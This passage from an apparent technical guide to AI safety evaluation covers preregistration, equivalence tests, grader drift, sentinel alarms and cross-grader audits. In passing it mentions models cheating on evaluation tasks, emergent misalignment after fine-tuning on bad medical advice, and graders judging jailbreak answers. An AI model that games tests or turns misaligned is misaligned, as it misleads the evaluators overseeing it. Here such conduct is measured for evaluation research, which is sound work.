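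The highest of these figures is more than 20 times the lowest, though the model is the same. An evaluator can count a cheated task as a failure, exclude it or count it as a success, and each choice suits a different question. If the question is whether the model can do the work properly, a cheated task is not a success, but it isn't clear evidence of inability either, because the model might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. A team that chooses its rule after seeing the three results could make the model look modest or alarming, so the plan should state the rule and define cheating.

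The plan should also state how many comparisons the team will make. If a team tests eleven outcomes at the usual 5% level and none of the effects is real, it has a 43% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹¹, if the tests are independent). Zhang and Yang had eleven main outcomes and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values and compares each with its own threshold. Their third-smallest p-value, about 0.045, would have counted as significant on its own, but it was above its threshold of about 0.014 (3/11 × 0.05).

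Naming fewer main outcomes is simpler. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misleading passages cause language models to answer questions wrongly. It has two primary comparisons and treats all other results as descriptive. Each primary comparison has a 97.5% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at about 5%. The imaginary team has a single primary outcome, so it needs no correction. If it breaks the results down by type of harm, it should label those figures as secondary.

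### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A result that is "not significant" can't support a team's claim that its fine-tuning did not make the model less safe. In the version of the experiment with 100 requests per arm, a measured gap of 4.5 points would not be significant, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to +14 points. The data would be compatible with both no effect and a large rise in harmful answers.

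To claim that there is no meaningful effect, the team first chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference it will treat as unimportant. It then runs *two one-sided tests* to see whether the data rule out a fall as large as the margin and whether they rule out a rise that large. The team can claim equivalence only if the data rule out both.

Suppose the margin is 3 points and each model is tested on 1,000 requests. The measured rates are 12.0% for the original model and 12.7% for the fine-tuned one, a difference of 0.7 points with a standard error of 1.47 points.

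- Ruling out a fall of 3 points: (0.7 + 3) / 1.47 = 2.52 standard errors, p = 0.006
- Ruling out a rise of 3 points: (3 − 0.7) / 1.47 = 1.56 standard errors, p = 0.059

An ordinary significance test gives p = 0.63, which many readers would mistake for proof that nothing had changed. The team has narrowly failed to rule out a 3-point rise, so it can't claim equivalence. The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion, because it runs from −1.7 to +3.1 points, just past the margin. (It is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.) With 2,000 requests per arm and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between −1.0 and +2.4 points, and the team could claim equivalence.

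To set the margin, the team must judge how much extra harm would matter and allow for grader error. With 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the measured difference in rates is 0.70 times the true difference, so a margin of 3 measured points allows a true rise of 4.3 points. Differential grader error can also hide a real rise.

When Zhu and Zhang compared repeats on the same day with repeats on different days, they decided in advance to treat a difference in agreement of less than 0.03 as no real change. The difference was 0.005 in both rounds, but their rule did not account for the uncertainty of that estimate. In the first round, the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.04, too wide to establish equivalence. The larger second round narrowed it to between −0.01 and 0.03, which they report as entirely inside the 0.03 margin.

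Zhang and Yang instead worked out their margins from the data. For each nonsignificant result, they calculated the smallest margin it would have passed. They acknowledge that this only rules out effects of at least that size and does not show equivalence.

One of their results shows the danger of reading too much into a non-significant test. In an exploratory analysis, giving old and new graders the same list of a proposal's defects seemed to narrow the gap between their scores by 0.214 standard deviations more than a placebo list did. A preregistered replication on another family of models gave −0.082, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to +0.33. The paper's main text calls the replication "null", but the interval includes the original estimate. An appendix gives better advice, which is to treat a result this imprecise as inconclusive.

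### How freezing worked in two studies

Most plans change during a long study, so the manifest needs a rule for amendments. Each amendment should have a date, a reason and a note of which results the team had already seen. The team keeps the earlier version. If it changes an analysis after seeing the relevant results, that analysis counts as exploratory.

Zhang and Yang kept a log of this kind for a study they divided into six stages. Before collecting any grader output for a stage, they locked its settings, prompts and analysis code with SHA-256 hashes. They made 14,882 grader calls in all and logged 17 amendments of very different kinds.

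Some amendments were repairs. An early one raised the limit on reply length, which had cut off 18 of 202 replies from one grader, and another only changed a memory setting. A third added 114 missing scores, which increased a sample from 21 proposals to the planned 40. Other amendments added new tests, including the replication of the defect-list result, with their own rules fixed before the first call.

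Seven of the 17 amendments came after the researchers had drafted the paper. Four of these only added analyses of outputs the study already had. According to the paper, the researchers documented every amendment before unblinding the result it affected, but that is less reassuring for an analysis planned after someone had read the main results. The paper labels five of the late analyses as exploratory. The number of amendments is therefore a poor guide to a study's quality, and a reader should look at their dates and labels.

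Fixing the sample size also helped. A comparison with a control group looked significant with 9 proposals, but the effect disappeared at the planned 20. A team free to stop at any time might have published the early result.

Wang and colleagues had to decide what to do about an error that turned up after the freeze. They started with 1,100 candidate questions and used two language models to flag possible faults, which a person then reviewed. Every model test used the resulting release, version 1.0.0, which had 959 questions in its main set. Six people who had not written the questions then checked a sample of 150, with two reading each question.

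Both readers approved 149 of the 150. In the remaining one, the question was about Jamie Elliott but the passages described James Harry Elliott, and it was unclear whether they were the same person. A third reader confirmed the fault. The researchers reported it and did not change the release or the models' answers.

This was reasonable. Each model's main figures rest on at least 387 questions, so one faulty question can move them by at most 0.26 points, while the main difference in the study was 46 points. Correcting it would have created a second version of the dataset for almost no benefit. But the audit doesn't show that the other questions are sound. If the sample is treated as random, one fault in 150 is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 3.7%, or roughly 35 of the 959 questions. The readers also assumed that the source facts were correct. If they had found faults in a tenth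 of the sample, the researchers would have needed to issue a new version and run the models again.

### Objections to freezing

Freezing a manifest also freezes any mistakes in it. Zhang and Yang planned to test whether recalibrating an old grader's scores would make its top 30% of proposals match its replacement's more closely. But their method of recalibration could not change the order of the scores, so the frozen test was bound to show no benefit. They reported the null result as planned, then added an analysis, labelled as post hoc, in which the rate of disagreement over whether a proposal passed a fixed score fell from 32.7% to 19.1% after recalibration.

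Readers can see both results and know which one the researchers had planned, so the mistake did little damage. A trial run of the analysis on invented data would probably have exposed the mistake before the freeze. Such a run costs any team little, since it requires no model calls.

If the setup is at fault, a team can stop and freeze a new version. Zhu and Zhang had required at least two hours between repeats on the same day, but their scheduling program allowed a gap of 10.6 minutes. The program could not parse the format of the run's labels and let the run proceed by default. The researchers set aside the 618 attempts already made, disclosed them and started again under a new frozen plan. They also rewrote the program to reject anything it could not parse.

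A team can still explore after freezing its manifest, although critics can also object that a fixed plan discourages this. The team only has to label unplanned analyses, and a promising one can become the main test of the next experiment. Freezing too early is a real problem, though, and Zhu and Zhang did this when they set thresholds before measuring the noise. They also note that preregistration is still rare in research on language processing, although researchers have proposed and debated it.

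Freezing is harder to defend when the aim is to find the limit of a model's abilities. Somebody trying to misuse a model can rewrite a prompt as often as they like, so a safety test with one fixed prompt may underestimate the risk. Better prompts can substantially improve a model's performance. Across six benchmarks, the automated prompt search in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* matched existing search methods or beat them by up to 14% with the same budget. Because those methods had also improved their prompts, the gain over an untuned prompt could be larger.

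A team can deal with much of this by freezing the search instead of the prompt. The manifest would then fix the search method, number of attempts, practice items and rule for choosing a winner, and the team would test the winning prompt on items the search had never used. *Articulation Upper Bounds* has a similar safeguard, which keeps the starting prompt unless the new one does better on held-out data. In a two-arm experiment, both models need the same search budget, or the difference between them may only reflect that the team tried harder on one. The result is still a lower limit on what the model can do, because an attacker with more time or a better method might get further.

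## Telling a changed grader from a changed model

A manifest records the name of the grader a team chose, but the provider can still change the model behind that name. If scores change and the team has saved the tested model's answers, it can grade them again, which will usually show whether the grader caused the change.

### Grading every answer again

Suppose the imaginary team had not shuffled its grading queue. It graded the original model's 1,000 answers one week and the fine-tuned model's 1,000 answers the next, and it now suspects that the provider updated the grader in between. It can put all 2,000 saved answers into one queue, in random order and without labels for the arms, and have one version of the grader score them in a single session. If the update caused the whole rise, the team should expect these results:

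| Grading | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each arm in its own week | 12.0% | 16.5% | +4.5 |
| Both arms with the earlier version | 12.0% | 12.0% | 0 |
| Both arms with the updated version | 16.5% | 16.5% | 0 |

The difference disappears whichever grader version the team uses for both arms, so it doesn't matter if the earlier one is gone. In practice, rerun noise will keep the difference from being exactly zero. Neither version gives the true harmful rate of 10%, because regrading makes the arms comparable but doesn't make the grader accurate.

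If the rise is still 4.5 points after regrading, the grader update did not cause it. The team then needs human labels to tell whether the model's behaviour changed or only its wording.

Using one version of the grader means keeping its instructions the same as well as its weights. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one grader model several equivalent wordings of its safety instructions. One group of wordings produced higher rates of responses graded harmful than the others in all four conditions. That group called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". A team that rewords the instructions before regrading only one arm could again mistake a change in the grader for a change in the model.

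The provider could also update the grader during the session. Random order spreads the effect over both arms, and the team can watch for signs of an update. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes checking the provider's system fingerprint on every grading call. Fingerprints were unreliable in Zhu and Zhang's tests, so stored sentinels are the better check.

*Scoring Workflow*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) documentation for its Inspect software, shows how to score one saved log with four different grader models in a few lines of code. New scores can overwrite the old ones or be stored beside them, and keeping both is better because a team can then count the verdicts that changed. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, the command of that name reuses the endpoint and settings in the log unless the user overrides them. If the provider has since changed the model behind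 that endpoint, the same command will run a different grader.

### Toxicity scores that went out of date

Researchers who measure toxic language had this problem years ago. Many relied on Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity and whose operators retrained it from time to time, often without an announcement. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old text with the service. Of the about 99,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test set, 21,744 had counted as toxic when the service scored them in or before 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023.

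They also regraded the stored outputs of models in HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 models and had been running for only about six months. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same text. Scores for the most recently added models did not change, so the ranking had been comparing older models under a stricter grader with newer models under a more lenient one.

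A changed grader also distorts comparisons between papers. For UDDIA, a technique for making models less toxic, one published toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when the service rescored the same outputs. A researcher who scored a new technique with the updated service but used UDDIA's published figure as the baseline could claim an improvement of nearly ten points that came entirely from the grader.

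Regrading only part of the data can create a new error. Researchers using RealToxicityPrompts usually report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and the service that graded the outputs had also labeled the prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues regraded the models' outputs but kept the old prompt labels, the models looked less toxic than when they regraded everything. A safety team that used a language model to sort its requests into categories such as "clearly harmful" and "borderline" has the same problem, and should repeat the sorting as well as the grading.

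For benchmarks that keep adding models, the researchers recommend having the service rescore a control set of texts each time a model is added. This control set is a sentinel set, though they don't use that term. If its scores change, the maintainers should regrade all the earlier models.

Sometimes regrading changes nothing important. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a study of medical agents, had two replacement graders score 2,520 saved outputs, and the order of the four main models stayed the same. Regrading was still worthwhile because the original scores alone could not have shown this.

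A team may also lose access to its original grader. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and document researchers' heavy dependence on it. After it closes, anyone who wants to compare a new model with one that Perspective graded will need the old model's saved outputs and will have to grade both models' outputs with a different tool.

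### An alarm for answers that keep arriving

Regrading suits an experiment that has finished. A company that grades its product's answers every day needs to know *when* to regrade, since repeating the whole archive each week would be expensive. Li proposes an alarm based on stored sentinels with human labels. For a product with one *rubric*, meaning one quality that the grader scores, such as helpfulness, it works like this:

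1. The grader scores the whole sentinel set once, then rescores one randomly chosen sentinel at a steady rate, for example after every five ordinary answers.
2. The program turns the difference between the grader's score and the human score, which both run from 0 to 1, into a rescaled gap:

   gap = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

   It is 0.5 when the two agree, lower when the grader is harsher and higher when it is more generous. The *baseline* is the average gap from the first scoring of the whole set.
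3. The program calculates a betting score:

   e = 1 + λ × (baseline − gap)

The number λ is the size of the bet that the grader has become harsher. The program may use only earlier results to choose it.
4. The program multiplies all the betting scores and raises the alarm when the product reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of rubrics and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

A second running product uses (gap − baseline) instead, to catch a grader that has become more lenient. (One sentence in Li's paper gives the two directions the other way round, but the formula is clear.)

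If the grader hasn't changed, the betting scores average 1, so their running product has no tendency to grow, like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. Ville's inequality limits the gambler's chance of *ever* reaching 40 dollars to 1 in 40, however long the game lasts. With one rubric and α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 2/0.05 = 40. Each of the two running products therefore has at most a 1 in 40 chance of a false alarm, and the total chance is at most 5%. This bound holds even if the team looks at the result after every sentinel and stops whenever it likes.

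If the grader becomes harsher and the gap is always 0.1 below the baseline, each betting score is 1.1 with λ = 1. After 38 sentinels the product is 1.1³⁸, or about 37.4, and the 39th raises it to 41.1 and sets off the alarm. With one sentinel for every five answers, the alarm goes off after 195 answers.

Real gaps vary from one sentinel to the next, which slows the alarm. If the betting score is 1.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half, it still averages 1.1, but one of each multiplies to 1.12 instead of 1.21, and the product typically takes about 65 sentinels to reach 40. The shift in the example is also large, because a rescaled gap of 0.1 means 0.2 on the grader's own scale. The largest average shift in the real version change that Li tested was 0.072, or 0.036 after rescaling. Even if every gap were exactly that size, reaching 40 would take 105 sentinels at λ = 1.

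The grader in the running example would be even harder to catch. Its specificity falls from 95% to 90%, so it flags 10% of the harmless sentinels instead of 5%. With the largest bet the method allows, each flag multiplies the lenient-or-harsh product by about 1.90 and each unflagged answer by about 0.95. A higher score here means "harmful", so the product based on gap − baseline is the one that grows. The alarm would typically need about 180 harmless sentinels, which at the rate above means 900 ordinary answers, and by then the team could have graded most of an arm. Shuffling and regrading are clearly better protection for a two-arm experiment.

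### Deciding whether the product got worse

The sentinel alarm shows that the grader changed, but the company mainly wants to know whether its product changed. In Li's design, a second monitor checks for drops in the product's scores. A cheap grader scores every answer, and the main grader scores a sample of them. The monitor tracks each combination of topic and rubric separately because, in a test where quality fell slightly on one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop.

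If the grader becomes harsher, the product's scores fall too, and this second monitor may go off first. The company therefore waits for a fixed number of further answers, called the *guard window*, to see whether the sentinels also trigger an alarm.

| Product monitor | Sentinel monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | None |
| Alarm or no alarm | Alarm before the guard window closes | Judge |
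| Alarm | No alarm, or one after the window closes | System |

"Judge" means the grader changed, and "system" means the product changed. A longer window allows more time for the sentinels to detect a changed grader, but it also delays reports of a real fault in the product.

Li tested the method on two human-rated sets of about 1,500 items each: HelpSteer2, which contains assistants' answers to user requests, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of online posts. For each condition, Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items from stored scores and introduced a change after item 300. The main setup had 200 sentinels, one after every five items, and allowed each monitor a 10% chance of a false alarm.

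In one test, the grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more generous on average. The method detected the change in 60 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 50 of 60 TL;DR streams, typically about 500 items later. (Another table gives 97% for the same HelpSteer2 setup.) With only 50 sentinels, one after every 20 items, it detected 4 of 60. The method never attributed the grader change to the product, but this is limited evidence that it can tell the two apart. The product monitor looks only for falling scores, so a more generous grader cannot set it off, as Li acknowledges.

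The harder test kept the same model but told it to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered the product's scores and could trigger a false accusation. These are the numbers of streams, out of 120 on each dataset, in which the method returned "judge":

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 | 115 |
| 150 items | 102 | 119 |
| 300 items | 110 | 120 |

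The stricter instructions lowered scores further on the summaries, which made the change easier to catch. (The paper's abstract gives the TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the table covers 120 streams.)

Li counts all 110 as correct, but in half of the 120 streams the product had also become worse. The method has no verdict for a simultaneous change, and returns "judge" by design because a changed grader makes the product alarm untrustworthy. It therefore did not report a real decline in quality in 53 of the 110 HelpSteer2 streams. A company that receives this verdict should still check its product by regrading saved answers from before and after the alarm with the current grader and seeing whether the scores still fall.

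With too few sentinels, the method can attribute a change in the grader to the product, which is worse than a delay. When Li used 50 sentinels at the slower rate, with a large artificial shift in the grader and a guard window of 50, this happened in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams where only the grader had changed. The product monitor grades many more items, so it reacted to the harsher grader roughly 300 items before the sentinels did. A company that improves its product monitor may therefore need more sentinels too.

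The method also misses real faults. In streams where only the product got worse, it returned "system" in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 cases but "none" in 17. It cannot recognise the second cause of the false 4.5-point rise, in which an unchanged grader scores the new model wrongly because of its style. The sentinel scores would stay the same while the product's scores changed, and if the product's scores fell far enough, the method would return "system".

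Many teams instead compare recent sentinel scores with the baseline using an ordinary significance test, and repeat the test each time a new score arrives. On streams where nothing changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, against 3% for Li's method. If the tests were independent, 27 weekly checks at the 5% level, about half a year's worth, would be enough to give a 75% chance of at least one false alarm.

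Page–Hinkley, a classical alarm rule that Li tuned on 60 unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 but detected only 8% of the changes to the more generous Gemini grader. The comparison supports using a rule designed for repeated checks, though the evidence comes from ratings of helpfulness and summaries. Safety verdicts are often yes or no, and harmful cases may be rare, so a safety team should simulate the alarm with its own sentinels before relying on it.

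### Replacing a grader on purpose

A team may also have to replace its grader, perhaps because the provider is retiring it. The team can't assume a newer model will be better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, and successive MiniMax releases, as graders. According to Zhang and Yang, the only dependable gain in accuracy was from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

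In their own study, Zhang and Yang describe a grader's score with a simple formula:

score = g(w · z + b)

The grader's assessments on separate criteria are z, the weight it gives each one is w, b is a constant that raises or lowers every result, and g converts the result into a final score. A new version of the grader can change any of these.

| What changes | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The constant b: a *moved origin* | Scores rise or fall together, in the same order | Calibrate, by converting old scores to the new scale |
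| The weights w: a *changed order* | Some answers swap places | Rescore everything with the new grader, or keep the old one |
| The conversion g becomes flat: *lost resolution* | Nearly every answer gets the same score | Do not use the new grader |

Calibration can't fully convert old scores to a new grader's scale if the two graders rank answers differently. Suppose a safety grader rates answers from 0 to 10 on how much usable detail they contain and how willing they sound. Answer A declines politely but leaks a lot of detail (8 for detail, 2 for willingness). Answer B is eager but nearly useless (2 for detail, 7 for willingness). A grader that gives detail a weight of 0.3 and willingness 0.7 scores A at 3.8 and B at 5.5. If the new version swaps the weights, A gets 6.2 and B gets 3.5. Any conversion that keeps higher scores higher will leave B above A. More generally, any conversion must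 give two answers with the same old score the same converted score, even if the new grader would score them differently.

The researchers tested three pairs of open models on 348 research proposals adapted from submissions to machine-learning conferences, which human reviewers had already assessed. Forty-eight of the proposals served as sentinels: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The shifts below are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

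| Replacement | Shift on sentinels | Shift on other proposals | Turnover in the top 30% | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | Moved origin |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | Changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | Lost resolution |

Mistral is the most striking case, though its average shift gives little idea of the problem. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so the final score was no longer informative. The rest of its output still was. It wrote a different explanation for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old version's had. Someone who read a few of the explanations would probably have thought the grader was working well, but counting how often it gave each score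 would have revealed the fault.

The change of version may not explain all of the 59% turnover. If 93% of proposals share one score, at most 7% can rank above them, so at least 23 of the 30 percentage points in the "top 30%" depend on how the program breaks ties. The old version also replaced 38% of its own top group on a second run. After subtracting the average turnover between runs of the same version, Zhang and Yang attribute about 14 points to the change of version for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. Those figures come from a second comparison, in which Mistral's total turnover works out to only about 34%. By this measure Gemma changed most, although its average score moved least.

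Sentinels can also give a poor estimate of how much a grader has changed. Gemma's shift towards strictness was 0.30 SD on the sentinels but 0.11 SD on the other proposals, with a 95% interval that included zero. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. The average shift therefore depends heavily on the mix of proposals. The new version would be about 0.06 SD stricter on average with equal thirds, and about 0.24 SD stricter if half the proposals came from the weakest group and the rest were split evenly between the other two. Safety teams should therefore report shifts separately for clearly harmful, borderline and clearly harmless sentinels.

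Sentinels can also understate a shift. When the researchers compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the shift towards strictness was 0.45 SD on the sentinels and 0.73 SD on the larger set. The pass-or-fail result changed for 12.5% of the proposals in the sentinel set and 33% of those in the larger set.

Gemma 4, the newer grader, agreed with the human reviewers' ratings of soundness more closely than any of the other five open models did, so it could be the best choice for new work. Switching to it could still make a comparison with Gemma 3's old scores invalid.

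### A trial before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 grading calls before a new version scores anything important. Both versions score the same sentinels, and the team checks for the three failures in order:

1. Does one score account for more than half of the new grader's results, or are its average scores for sound and flawed items less than 0.30 SD apart? If so, the team should not use it.
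2. Do the two versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a second run? If so, the team should rescore everything or keep the old grader.
3. Do more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions change? If so, the team should calibrate the old scores.

The order matters because calibration can make a useless grader look repaired. A formula can match the old and new graders' average scores even if the new grader gives almost everything the same score.

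The two checks for lost resolution should be used together. When the researchers drew new samples from Mistral's sentinels, the separation between sound and flawed proposals triggered the warning only 51% of the time, because it was close to the threshold. The share of identical scores was a much clearer signal. For the Qwen and Gemma pairs, 16 to 24 sentinels usually gave the same diagnosis as the full set, provided they included both sound and flawed proposals.

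The trial is promising, but its evidence for the full sequence of questions is limited. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of the data. They then tested the rule on two new pairs, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and it correctly indicated that both new graders still worked and that the scores needed calibration. But the rule they froze for those tests covered only the separation of sound from flawed items and the pass-or-fail disagreement, not the second question, about ranking.

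That omission matters because all three open pairs fail the ranking check. A team that applied the check literally would rescore or keep the old grader even for Qwen, which the paper treats mainly as a case for calibration. The OpenAI pair also agreed less across versions than either version did with itself (0.85 against 0.89 and 0.92, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). Calibration helped Qwen's average but explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. A team might accept that if it needs only a rough average, but it should rescore the answers if it needs to know which ones are harmful.

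A failed trial shows that a grader is unreliable only for the task and instructions used in that trial. When the researchers reworded the new Mistral version's scoring instructions without changing their meaning, the spread of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94. On 48 pieces of code, half with bugs, the new version's scores did not collapse, and the most common score made up only 31% of the results. A good result on research proposals would therefore be weak evidence that a grader works on phishing emails.

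The thresholds also need changing for safety verdicts. A yes-or-no grader has only two possible results, so one of them will nearly always make up more than half of the verdicts. The imaginary team should instead check the new grader's sensitivity and specificity on the sentinels, and count how many saved answers change verdict in each direction. Suppose the old and new graders each flag 120 of the same 1,000 answers, but only 80 answers are flagged by both. Both flag rates are 12%, but 80 verdicts have changed, 40 in each direction. If the old grader changes only 10 verdicts when it scores the saved answers twice, the new grader is applying a different standard, and the team should use it to regrade both arms before comparing them.

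## Comparing graders with each other and with people

If a grader misreads the fine-tuned model's style, regrading can't reveal the error because the grader repeats it. To find such errors, the team has to compare the grader's verdicts with those of another grader or a person.

A full cross-evaluator audit has five steps:

1. Shuffle the saved answers from both arms and have a grader from another model family score them, using the same written definition of harm.
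2. Measure how often the two graders agree, separately for each arm.
3. Recalculate the main effect under each grader.
4. Draw a random sample of answers from each arm, including answers that the grader passed, and have people label them without seeing the arm or the verdict.
5. Use the labels to estimate the grader's error rates in each arm and correct the result.

Adding a second grader takes only 2,000 more calls and lets the team check whether its conclusion depends on which grader it chose. Finding out which grader is right requires human labels, which cost far more, so the team should budget for them when it writes the manifest.

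### Agreement beyond chance

Take two graders like the old and new ones above, which each flagged 120 of the same 1,000 answers but only 80 in common.

| | Grader B: harmful | Grader B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: harmful | 80 | 40 |
| Grader A: harmless | 40 | 840 |

The graders agree on 920 of the 1,000 answers, or 92%. That sounds impressive, but a useless grader that passed everything would agree with grader A 88% of the time, because most of A's verdicts are "harmless". *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if they flagged answers at their usual rates but without regard to content:

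kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both graders flag 12% of answers, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.789. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.62. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on how common harmful verdicts are. Suppose both graders had flagged only 20 answers and passed 900, and each had again flagged 40 that the other passed. They would still agree on 92% of answers, but kappa would be 0.29. A rule such as "kappa must exceed 0.6" therefore requires different levels of agreement on different benchmarks, so a team should publish the four counts along with kappa.

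The counts also show whether the disagreements cancel out, as they do in the table. If A had flagged all 80 disputed answers and B had passed them, agreement would still be 92%, but A would report 16% and B 8%. A split like that in only one arm would create an 8-point effect. The rise in the running example is just 45 verdicts in 1,000, so it could appear in one grader's results and not another's even if the two agreed on 95% of answers.

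### Shared errors and different definitions

Two graders can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose the second grader also counts an explanation of phishing as help with phishing, and flags the same 90 harmless answers from the fine-tuned model. Kappa would be close to 1, and both graders' results would show the false rise.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found shared errors of this kind when it compared four safety graders with human labels on answers to jailbreaks. For several of the 100 harmful requests in the study, the graders were almost unanimous and mostly wrong, and a majority vote gives little protection against errors that most graders share. The researchers also checked how well each grader did on answers that the other three had all misjudged. If the graders' errors were unrelated, each should have done about as well as usual. But three of the graders, which scored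 between 51% and 59% overall, got only 17% to 30% of these answers right.

Low agreement can come from different definitions of harm rather than from a grader's mistakes. One grader may count an answer as harmful if the model complied, and another only if the answer would be useful to an attacker. If a model complies with a request for a phishing email but writes an incoherent one, these graders will give opposite verdicts, and both will be right by their own definitions. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* follow the compliance definition, so malicious code can count as harmful even if it would not run. A grader that looks for usable information would score badly against those labels even if it applied its own definition correctly.

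The team should read a few dozen disagreements before drawing conclusions from a low kappa. If many of them arise because the graders apply different definitions, the team can record compliance and usefulness as separate verdicts and compare the graders on each.

### Does the conclusion survive another grader?

A team mostly needs to know whether a different grader would change its conclusion, and agreement between graders on single answers doesn't reliably show that. Four recent studies recalculated their results under different graders. Only one is about safety, but together they cover a useful range of outcomes.

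*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, and found that the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. Grok 4.3 graded the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample. The two graders agreed on 97.6% of the 2,634 answers for which both returned a verdict, with a kappa of 0.95.

In 56 of the 62 disagreements, Gemini accepted an answer that Grok had rejected, so accuracy in the sample was 58.5% under Gemini and 56.6% under Grok. But the estimated effect of the passage was nearly the same, at −0.150 under Grok and −0.152 under Gemini, or about 15 percentage points. Gemini's extra leniency must therefore have raised accuracy almost equally in the two arms. Both graders were given the verified answer, which makes this task much easier than judging harm.

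The safety study, *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026), compared ways to handle harmful examples in a training set. Epifano fine-tuned models on data that included bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. With the data untouched, 28.5% of the main model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples lowered this to 26.8%, and replacing the same examples with corrected answers lowered it to 19.5%.

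Three graders scored every answer in most of the experiments: GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ten of the main comparisons have results under all three, and eight of those lead to the same conclusion whichever grader is used, including the advantage of correcting over deleting. The other two involve very small effects:

- Deleting a quarter of the bad examples, compared with leaving the data alone, gave a clear reduction under GPT-4o but an unresolved result under the other two. Luna's estimate was a fall of 1.7 points.
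- Two ways of repairing a misaligned model, both using correct medical answers, were equivalent under GPT-4o and Luna. Gemini found a difference of 0.6 points, which was statistically detectable but well inside the margin for equivalence.

Epifano had also decided in advance when Luna could replace GPT-4o as the main grader. Their scores had to correlate at 0.9 or higher, and every comparison in the first batch of experiments had to keep its sign in every training run. Luna passed, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.90 on which answers were misaligned. This is a good rule to copy because it tests the conclusions as well as the verdicts. But it compares Luna with GPT-4o instead of with people, so a grader that shared GPT-4o's mistakes would pass more easily. All three graders also used the instructions from the original emergent misalignment research. Those instructions had led to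 a misreading of the story-writing model in the Georgia Tech project, and a flaw in them could affect all three graders.

Changing the grader has more effect when models are close together, or when one of them is related to the grader. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, tested whether models notice needs that a user has implied but not stated. GPT-5.4 wrote the scoring criteria and graded the answers. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 regrade seven models' answers from 50 of the dialogues. These are the overall scores, out of 100, for four of the seven:

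| Tested model | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 | Graded by Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |

GPT-5.5 came first under the grader from its own family, and Qwen came first under the other two graders. GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each got their highest score from the grader in their own family. If the choice of grader made no difference, this pattern would have a 1 in 27 chance of occurring, though nobody predicted it. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

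Harfi and colleagues make their strongest claim about the part of the benchmark that tests whether a model adds something useful after the user has signed off. GPT-5.5 led this part under all three graders, but its lead over the second-placed model was 25.5 points under GPT-5.4, 8.2 under Claude and 5.0 under Kimi. The researchers sensibly treat the smaller figures as the more cautious estimates. Even those may reflect GPT-5.4's influence, because all three graders used the criteria it had written.

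This problem affects the imaginary team less because it is comparing two versions of the same model, so any family preference should mostly cancel out. A study that compares the safety of models from different companies can't count on this.

### When two graders agree on a winner

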